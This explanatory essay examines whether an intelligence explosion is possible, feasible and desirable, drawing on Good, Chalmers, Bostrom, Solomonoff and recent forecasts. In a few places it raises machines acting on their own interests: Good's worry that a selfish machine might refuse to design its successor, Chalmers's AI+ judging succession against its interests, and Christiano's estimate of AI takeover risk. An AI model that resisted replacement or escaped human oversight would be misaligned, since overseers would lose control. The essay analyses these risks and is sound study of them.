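# Is an intelligence explosion possible, feasible and desirable?

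## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next. In this process, people may still do much of the work, and the gains may speed up or fade. Recursive self-improvement amounts to an intelligence explosion only when it compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Many who write about intelligence explosions expect one to lead to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost all intellectual work.

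### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its usual form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In plain steps:

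1. People build a machine that beats every human at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing such machines is a kind of intellectual work, so the machine does it better than its makers.
3. The machine designs a successor that its makers could not have designed.
4. The successor is a better designer again, and the process repeats.

Step 4 carries the explosion, and Good left it implicit, as the Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes. The first three steps give one better machine. For an explosion the rounds have to come quickly and the gains must not shrink too fast, and the passage contains no evidence about either, so "unquestionably" is too strong. (The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later spelled out premises that Good had skipped.)

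Good did not need to assume that the machine surpasses humans at every intellectual task. A machine that was superhuman at designing AI but mediocre at poetry could still carry out steps 2 to 4. The machine doesn't have to be conscious either. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give the example of chess programs, which pursue a goal very effectively, though we need not assume that they are conscious.

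Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### How developers build AI, and where AI can help

Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. Such a network is a very long list of adjustable numbers, plus a procedure for combining them with an input (a question, say) to produce an output. A training program sets these numbers. It gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions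 of words. After this phase, called pretraining, developers train the model further on conversations and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

How well a trained neural network performs depends mostly on four things: algorithms, training compute, data and experiments. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure for training it. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Data is the text, images and practice problems the network learns from. Researchers can predict little from theory about which algorithms and data will work, so they test ideas in experiments on small networks and use the most successful ones in large networks. Experiments also need chips, so they compete with training for compute.

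"AI improving AI" means that an AI system does part of the work on any of these. Here is an example of one round of the loop, with invented figures. A company asks its current model to find ways to train the next one with less compute. Copies of the model read the existing training code, propose three hundred changes, write the code for each and test them on small networks. Nearly all of the changes are useless, but one lets a network reach the same score with half the compute. The company's engineers check that it still works at a larger scale, then use it to train the new model on the chips they already own. They can train the model they had planned in half the time, or take the full time and get a more capable one. Either way, the new model then takes over the search for improvements.

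Ord uses "generation time" for the time one trip around the loop takes, which he says could be months or years for many such loops. He also lists real counterparts to the pieces of the example. Researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training networks (2016) and a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022), the operation that takes up most of a network's computing time.

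The example describes the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also describes two slower loops, in which AI improves chip technology and expands chip production by building new factories. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since developing a new model takes less time than building a factory. If software improvements alone produced rapid and accelerating progress, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, which is the subject of much of the recent debate.

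The software loop can make AIs more intelligent or let more of them run on the same chips, and strictly only the first is an "intelligence explosion". If an improvement halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which doubles the AI workforce without making any AI more intelligent. Ord points out that several recent mathematical models describe only this second process, which he calls an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI workforce could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do some of each.

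The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed could substitute for quality, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand subjective years might never reach a human insight. The analogy applies less well to an AI workforce that starts at the level of good human researchers, because such researchers do make discoveries when given enough time.

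### Help, automation, acceleration, singularity

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and from gains that explode to gains that quickly fizzle out. Other writers use the term for only one end of that range.

The mildest case is AI that helps researchers by writing code, searching the literature or setting up experiments, while people do the rest. The work left to people limits how much research speeds up. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast.

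Full automation means that AI systems can do all the work of AI research at least as well as human researchers. It need not make research faster. A laboratory that replaced a thousand researchers with a thousand AI systems of equal ability and speed would get its results no sooner. People expect automation to speed up research because AI workers are easy to copy. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, pointed out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal, but copying its memory into the next one costs little.

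Acceleration is an increase in the pace of progress. If AI makes a laboratory three times as fast and the laboratory then stays at that speed, progress has sped up once. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of AI adds more speed than obstacles take away. Progress can also accelerate without AI, when companies hire more people and buy more chips. An intelligence explosion does not strictly require continuing acceleration, since one very large jump in speed could also fit years of progress into months. The usual reason for expecting an explosion, though, is that each generation of AI would speed up the development of the next.

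The most extreme of the four is a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity grows past every finite value before some fixed date. Exponential growth never does this, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any given date. But if the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord uses this sequence to explain a model by Solomonoff, in which faster computers speed up digital researchers, who then develop the next generation of computers sooner.

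Solomonoff's own equations are worth a look, since they are an early attempt to put Good's idea into numbers. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, machines included, starting at 1. In his model the community grows each year by the money spent on machines times the computing power that a dollar buys, and computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to *c*. Put together, these give

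d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

where *R* stands for yearly spending and *A* is a constant, chosen to match the pace of the time, when computing costs halved every four years. The square on the right-hand side is what matters. A community twice as large grows about four times as fast once *c* is big, and a quantity that grows like that reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff started the clock when machines equal to the whole human community would cost 100 million dollars. With ten million dollars of spending a year, infinity arrived about 11 years later.

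He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. Ord takes the same view of all models of this kind and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Ord also shows that there can be no singularity if every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, even a day, because only finitely many trips fit in before any date, and a finite number of finite gains never adds up to infinity. Growth could still be far faster than exponential, so ruling out a singularity does not rule out an explosion.

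Outside mathematics, "singularity" has a looser meaning, which Vinge made popular: the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which existing ways of predicting human affairs stop working. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential". In the mathematical sense, those statements contradict each other, because an exponential curve has no singularity.

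### From speculation to company plans

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing, who thought in 1951 that learning machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and finds the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 paper by Good. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to one. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at greater expense one with that of a baby, then for a little more one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing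 larger. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a limit but thought this unlikely.

Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, but by 1965 he was saying only that one would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge, who relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's dates have passed, but the end of Vinge's range has not. A missed date does not refute the mechanism, because Good's four steps do not include a date for the first machine. It does show that the argument can persuade able people for decades while no machine is anywhere near the first step. Solomonoff, who listed a self-improving machine as a milestone for AI, acknowledged in 1985 that the General Problem Solver, an early program, had failed to improve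 its own methods, and that a later program called Eurisko had failed to find good rules of thumb for its own use.

Around 2000 the emphasis moved from forecasting to design. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a system able to improve its own intelligence, and Ord cites his 2001 work for the phrase "recursive self-improvement". That year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how one might build such a system to be benevolent, developing the proviso about docility to which Good had given only half a sentence. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and needed new insight more than faster chips. Writing in 2007 for the same organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he divided talk of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, in which technological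 progress speeds up further progress along smooth curves; the event horizon, based on Vinge's claim of unpredictability; and the intelligence explosion, based on Good's loop. He thought that people who mixed the three were combining incompatible claims.

By 2026, AI companies were saying that they were trying to build this loop. The main reason is that a candidate for the first step now exists. AI research consists largely of writing programs and running experiments on computers, and language models are good at writing programs. Anthropic, a leading developer, reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, although people still had to review that code and this became a bottleneck. A second reason is competition, because a company whose models speed up its research can hope to pull ahead of its rivals. Ord reports that leading companies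 increasingly talk of having an AI system do more of the work of designing and building its successor, and that they both hope and fear that this would radically accelerate progress. Several start-ups work only on recursive self-improvement.

An intelligence explosion raises three separate questions: whether it is possible, feasible and desirable. It is possible if nothing in logic, computation or physics rules it out. It is feasible if actual developers could achieve it with the compute, data, methods and time they have or could soon get. It is desirable if, under stated conditions and by a stated standard of value, it would be better all things considered than the available alternatives.

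## Why does an answer to one question not settle the others?

An intelligence explosion could be possible but not feasible, or feasible but not desirable. Everyday words such as "can" and "could" make these claims easy to confuse, and many people arguing about an explosion use evidence for one claim to support another.

### What exactly each question asks

People often use "possible" to mean "possible for all anyone knows", and something can be possible in this sense even if logic or physics forbids it. A 200-digit number may be prime for all anyone knows, but if it has a factor other than 1 and itself, it cannot be prime. Similarly, an undiscovered theorem might rule out long chains of self-improvement, in which case an intelligence explosion would already be impossible, even though nobody yet had grounds for saying so.

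Whether an intelligence explosion is feasible depends on the date. Perhaps no company could start one in 2027 but several could in 2035, even though the laws of physics would be the same.

Whether an intelligence explosion is desirable depends on the alternatives and on what one values. A closely supervised explosion may be better than an unsupervised one, and both may be worse than another twenty years of ordinary progress. Someone who mainly wants cures for people now alive could rank those three differently from someone who cares mostly about later generations.

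If an intelligence explosion is feasible, it must be possible, because developers cannot do what physics forbids. A proof that it is impossible would therefore also show that it is infeasible. This is the only implication connecting the three answers. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, and the implication rules out the two in which an explosion is feasible but impossible, leaving six consistent positions.

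Something possible may not be feasible. A crewed voyage to another star breaks no law of physics, but nobody can make one. Feasibility and desirability are also separate questions. Nuclear war has been feasible for decades, though hardly anyone wants it, and a cure for every cancer by next week would be very welcome but is not feasible. Even something feasible may not happen. The United States knew how to land people on the Moon after 1972 but did not go back for more than fifty years.

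### What kind of evidence bears on each

A proof that no system can keep designing better systems would show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and so would a physical limit on intelligence just above the human level. Feasibility is a question of measurement and engineering. Desirability depends on forecasts of the consequences, which are factual claims and can be wrong, and on values, which are needed to judge whether those consequences are good.

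In an early paper, *Is superhuman intelligence feasible, or even desirable?*, Anissimov and Mijic divided the objections into critiques of feasibility and critiques of desirability. They listed two under feasibility. One is that God made humans in his image, so a superior artificial being is a dubious idea. The other is that programmers who cannot write a decent operating system are unlikely to build a superintelligence. Only the second concerns feasibility, since better engineering would answer it. If the religious objection were sound, no amount of money or skill would help, so it concerns possibility. Anissimov and Mijic replied that AI could reach the human level once it had an organising theory like those of optics and aerospace. Language models have since become useful to researchers without such a theory, so arguments about feasibility can go out of date, unlike a valid proof.

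It is easy to read more into a measurement of AI progress than it shows. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, conducted a study inside Anthropic in late 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports in *Iron Makes Iron* that the finding made some prominent people in AI safety feel physically ill. Others doubted it, because Anthropic had redacted much of the data or because the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The economics writer Noah Smith notes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR had concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. The doubters were disputing the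 measurement, while those who felt ill had added a belief about where faster progress leads, which METR had not measured.

Similarly, the automation of AI research does not settle whether an intelligence explosion will follow. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), by Alan Chan and co-authors including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, states as fact that AI is rapidly automating AI research, but says only that this "could" lead to an explosion. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and his co-authors acknowledge that limits on hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns to research might stop it. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), Ball also expected substantial automation soon,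 but left open whether it would only speed up the familiar kind of AI development or change the nature of AI.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan extends the distinction to six steps: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. No step guarantees the next. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but by his account they ship products only somewhat faster, the benefit to users is unclear, and they still need engineers. He grants that the precedent is no guarantee. It is also weaker than it looks, because most of those companies were not building the AI that wrote their code, so their gains did not feed back into it. Observers disagree about AI laboratories for much the same reason. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some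 see the start of Good's loop in researchers' use of AI, while others see a change as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

### Four inferences that fail

"Nothing forbids it, so it is coming" skips two steps, from possible to feasible and from feasible to actual. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, spells out how much the skipped steps can contain. His subject is narrower than an explosion, namely a superintelligent system that gains catastrophic power within minutes to a couple of weeks. For that, the system has to exist. It must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and turn that knowledge into control quickly. The knowledge and control must be enough for catastrophe, and the system must soon misuse them. If each of those five conditions had a probability of 0.8 and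 they were independent, all five would hold with a probability of about 0.33. (The numbers are only an illustration, and conditions that tend to occur together would give a higher result.)

Luuk also simulated agents that make discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. An agent's intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* would be productive. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore

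*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

For a given pool, the ratio between two agents' chances is never larger than the ratio of their *β* values, so a perfect chooser is at most ten times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1. A test takes the same time whoever chooses it. The perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when tests ran at digital speed, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as in a physical laboratory. A system can therefore be far better than its rivals and still progress slowly. But Luuk assumed that intelligence never shortens a test, and he accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, so his result applies better to laboratories and factories than to the software loop.

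Terrible things do happen, so the harm an intelligence explosion would do is no reason to dismiss it as hype. AI companies do have a motive to exaggerate, because they profit when people think their products are immensely powerful. That motive makes their predictions weaker evidence that an explosion will happen, but it isn't evidence that one won't, so we need better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* accepts that the incentive is a reason to treat insiders' predictions with some skepticism. It adds that Hinton and Bengio, who do not speak for the AI companies, both expect superintelligence in as little as five years. Outsiders' forecasts are some help, although outsiders rely partly on what the companies publish.

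An intelligence explosion could be unstoppable without being desirable. People who cannot stop a hurricane still board up their windows. Anissimov and Mijic thought that superintelligence would be hard to avoid in the long run and concluded that people should study and steer it, which is more sensible than welcoming it because it can't be stopped. If an explosion were unavoidable, the useful question would be which kind is least bad.

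The premise is also weaker than it sounds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays a remark in *Being Against Handoverism* that some of the people who build AI want an outside force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. Competition may keep them from stopping alone, but that doesn't settle what companies or governments could do by agreement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity should refuse to build it.

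Finally, even if an intelligence explosion is far off, it does not follow that discussion of its value can wait. People closer to the event will know more, and some choices are better left to them, but waiting works only if enough time remains for whatever preparation turns out to be necessary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems, and that some useful work can begin now. Waiting also depends on everyone noticing when the time has come. Ball expects no single recognisable moment at which AI research becomes automated, and he expects nearly all of the automation to happen out of public view.

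In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below one half, though not far below. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 date would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Where the questions do meet

Whether people consider an intelligence explosion desirable affects whether it happens. If enough people in power judged it bad, they could limit the speed of AI progress, as Chan and his co-authors suggest, and forecasters would have to push back its expected arrival. Enthusiasm speeds up progress by drawing in money and talent. Forecasting an explosion therefore partly means forecasting what people will want. But laws and investment can't change whether an explosion is physically possible.

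How desirable an intelligence explosion would be also depends on how people bring it about. Ball defends using AI to improve AI, which he calls a longstanding practice, but thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. Narayanan expects less from automation than many people at AI companies do, but he similarly thinks the human bottleneck that slows research also keeps people in control.

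The kind of explosion that one person shows to be feasible may not be the kind that another shows to be desirable. A laboratory might get a fast explosion by leaving people out of the process. Checking every step might be safer, but the process might then be too slow to count as an explosion, or the laboratory might lose to a less careful rival. An argument that moves from one question to the next has to be about the same kind of explosion throughout.

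Decisions need both probability and value. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Someone has a credence of 0.9 that an explosion is possible, and of 0.3 that it is feasible within ten years if it is possible. Since nothing impossible is feasible, the credence that it is feasible within ten years is

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

An enthusiast and an opponent could both accept this figure, because it doesn't measure whether an explosion would be good. It also differs from the probability that an explosion will happen, which is 0.135 if there is an even chance that somebody would go ahead once one was feasible.

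Suppose the same person thinks an explosion would do 100 units of harm, and a safeguard that costs 1 unit would prevent a tenth of it. At a probability of 0.135, the safeguard's expected benefit is 0.135 × 10 = 1.35 units, which is more than it costs. If the harm were only 50 units, the expected benefit would fall to 0.675 units, which is less than it costs. Halving the probability would have the same effect. Deciding whether to adopt the safeguard therefore requires estimates of both how likely an explosion is and how much harm it would do.

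### Who gives which answers

Some people have held that an intelligence explosion is both possible and desirable, and have promoted it as a goal. The word "singularitarian" dates from 1991 and first meant someone who believed in the concept of a singularity, then later an activist for one. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that is possible, good for the world and something to work towards. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence. He still thought superintelligence was possible, but he changed his mind about whether building it would automatically turn out well.

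The science journalist John Horgan has called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, rejects that, citing the long exponential growth of computing. Whether believers find the idea comforting is not evidence for or against it.

The writers in the table below judge slightly different things. Kurzweil is writing about a whole period of very rapid technological change, which he expects around 2045. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, judge superintelligence however it arises, as does Aguirre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, likewise argues that AI will soon outperform human experts and that catastrophe is likely by default. The philosopher David Thorstad, who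 argues that improvements get harder to find, says his scepticism does not imply that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually but thinks language models are the wrong route.

The entry for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on a joint statement that he backed and that Anthropic co-founder Clark reproduced. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his answers in lectures that appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

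| Author | Possible? | Feasible? | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, around 2045 | Yes; he seems very confident of a good outcome, according to Anissimov and Mijic |
| Thorstad | Does not rule it out | Doubts it | Open |
| LeCun | Expects machines to surpass people eventually | Not with language models | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes, at an uncertain date | No, with anything like present methods |
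| Amodei | Yes, by implication | A real risk, at a pace that is hard to predict | Depends on control; a good outcome "is not guaranteed" |
| Christiano | Yes | Much faster progress within a year or two | Not at full speed, where he puts AI takeover near a coin flip |
| Aguirre | Yes | Within reach | No |

Nobody in the table calls an explosion impossible. Kurzweil and Aguirre agree that people could build superintelligence but disagree about whether they should, so better measurements of research speed would not by themselves narrow their disagreement. Thorstad and LeCun could be right to doubt that an explosion is feasible, and Aguirre could also be right that people should not try to build superintelligence, because doubting that an attempt would succeed does not justify making it.

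## What does the argument for a fast explosion assume?

Chalmers wrote a numbered argument that stated the premises Good had skipped, and Bostrom expressed Good's loop as an equation. Today, people who expect an explosion soon tend to rely on a third version, in which AI systems take over the work of AI companies' researchers.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's reasoning so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

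1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true even if years of AI progress were never compressed into months.

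Chalmers supports the first step in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so a close enough simulation of it should behave just as intelligently. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution was extremely lucky, or that some part of the mind isn't mechanical. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness isn't physical, but the argument is only about behaviour, and he sees little evidence that intelligent behaviour depends on anything a machine couldn't reproduce.

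The second step depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since more careful reproduction doesn't yield geniuses. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate simulation only gets closer to the original brain. Machine learning does look extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, so this step looks more plausible than it did in 2010, when Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. A model that learns by imitating human writing might still stop improving near the human level, although practice on problems with checkable answers has no obvious limit of this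 kind.

The third step is Good's loop. Let AI₁ be the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator. It uses its greater ability to build AI₂, which builds AI₃, and so on. For this chain to reach AI++, Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the designer that started the chain. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The chain would still continue forever, with every machine surpassing its maker, but no machine would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer.

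The thesis needs to hold for only one type of AI, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers defends it by pointing out that Alan Turing's ability differed fairly little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. The example shows that talent can matter enormously at one moment in the history of a field. Thorstad disputes that the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last, and the example doesn't show that it will be.

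The argument so far doesn't show that the explosion would be fast, because the proportionality thesis concerns how much better each generation is, not how long it takes to build. For speed, Chalmers relies on a separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He treats an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, though they reinforce each other. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker and also twice as fast, each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop the process before it reaches infinity. Waiting for experiments to finish would also slow the process, even for a designer who thinks a thousand times faster.

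### Can the argument do without "intelligence"?

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can double or explode. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this objection against Bostrom. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, answers him with a second version of the argument, which Chalmers had written to meet this objection.

This version uses two abilities. Call the first one G, and let it be programming, for example. Call the other H, and let it be something people care about more directly, such as doing science. The argument then needs three assumptions:

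- People can create systems that have more G than people have.
- Among the systems that follow, more G always brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems with G.
- A large enough increase in G eventually brings an increase in H.

If all three hold, both G and H explode. MIRI finds this formulation more plausible than Bostrom's, and it fits current AI better, because language models are far stronger at some tasks than at others. It also makes explicit an assumption hidden by the word "intelligence", that improving one ability improves the others. Programming ability might explode while the ability to run a clinical trial or negotiate a treaty barely improves. Chalmers replies that H need not rise in the same machine. An AI that is a poor chemist may still be good enough at designing AI to build one that is an excellent chemist. His reply seems right where a programmer can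 easily test the result, but less so where it takes years to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### What could go wrong, according to Chalmers

Chalmers sorts the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen into three groups, which he calls structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle means that no ability amplifies itself in the way the argument needs. If intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, an explosion is impossible, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. If humans are not quite clever enough to build something cleverer than themselves, an explosion is infeasible for them, although more able designers could still start one. Returns might also diminish, as in the halving series, which Chalmers considers the most serious structural obstacle. This would make an explosion impossible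 if it happened for every design, and infeasible if it happened only for the designs within reach. Chalmers also discusses the worry that small improvements might lead to a dead end, where every further small change makes things worse. He answers that designers can jump to a quite different design, whereas evolution has to get there gradually.

Correlation obstacles are cases in which G explodes but H does not. The explosion in G may not deserve to be called an intelligence explosion.

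With manifestation obstacles, the ability to build better systems exists but goes unused because of a defeater. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages. Motivational defeaters are unwillingness to continue and active prevention. They can apply to machines as well as people, since an AI+ might conclude that creating its own successor is against its interests. A situational defeater such as a severe shortage of energy or chips makes an explosion infeasible, whereas a motivational one such as a ban that developers obey leaves it feasible but stops it from happening. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it is blurred, since a shortage can be described either way.

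He thought the motivational defeaters were the most likely to prevent an explosion, though far from certain to do so. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. His forecast therefore depends partly on what people will want, whether or not they are right to want it.

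### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* asks how quickly a machine would go from the human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (*O*) is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence (*I*) grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

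Bostrom's worked example begins before the AI contributes anything. People supply a constant effort *c*, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing hardware and software together. Constant effort that produces exponential growth implies that recalcitrance is falling in proportion, so *R* = 1/*I*. Then the AI starts to contribute an effort equal to its own capability *I*. At the "crossover" its effort equals that of all the people, and the total has doubled. If recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way, the equation becomes

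d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

Measured in months *t* from the crossover, the solution is

*I*/*c* = 2^(*t*/18) / (2 − 2^(*t*/18))

The first doubling takes 7.5 months, instead of the 18 it would take without the AI's contribution. Capability has almost quadrupled after a year and grown about 25-fold after 17 months. Bostrom says it has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months (the formula gives 17.97). At 18 months the formula's denominator reaches zero and capability becomes infinite.

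As MIRI points out, Bostrom called the equations behind this curve "intended for illustration only" and expected recalcitrance to stop falling as the system neared physical limits, if not before. The equation is also continuous, so each gain adds to the research effort at once, without waiting for a new model to finish training. Ord showed that if every round takes some minimum time, however short, the curve no longer reaches infinity in finite time. Even with these simplifications, an 18-month rise is only a "moderate" takeoff in Bostrom's terms, because he reserves "fast" for one that takes minutes to days.

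The result depends on the assumption about recalcitrance. If the AI's effort still always equals its capability but recalcitrance (*R*) is constant, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and the system improves by the same amount every month. The result depends just as much on the assumption that human effort was constant before the crossover. If that effort had instead doubled every 18 months, the same record of progress would imply constant recalcitrance, and capability would grow exponentially after the crossover instead of becoming infinite at 18 months. Predicting an explosion from past progress therefore requires measuring past effort too.

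Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level, partly because a machine might reach that level before it had read very much, and then gain a great deal by reading the internet. Extra hardware might also let it run faster or in many copies. The first reason looks weaker now, because language models read much of the internet during pretraining, long before they could do research. The second looks stronger. Bostrom worried that the first such machine might already need an expensive supercomputer, which would make it hard to scale up, and leading models do need one for training. But after training, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies.

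### The version about automated research

In the third version, the software loop runs without people. A very large number of copies of an AI system do every job that an AI company's researchers do, using the chips the company already owns. If the loop speeds up faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, years of progress happen in months without any new chips.

In this argument, the first self-improving machine need only be as good as the people it replaces, because many copies of it can run at once and work faster than people do. Chalmers's argument requires the machine to be more intelligent than its creator, which is a harder starting point to reach. This version also gives researchers things to measure, such as the efficiency of algorithms or the share of research tasks that AI can do.

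Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts this version into a simulation with three uncertain quantities. The first is how much faster AI progress becomes once AI can do all the research, for which Forethought assumes somewhere between 2 and 32 times. The second is whether progress then accelerates, to which it gives a 60 per cent chance. The third is how far software efficiency can still rise before it meets fundamental limits. Here the assumed range runs from 6 to 16 factors of ten, so the top of the range is ten billion times the bottom. With the stock of chips held constant, the results are:

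| Progress achieved | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities assume that AI becomes able to do the research, so they leave out the chance that it never does. They are also uncertain because the three inputs are judgements. The exercise does help two people who disagree find out which of those inputs they disagree about.

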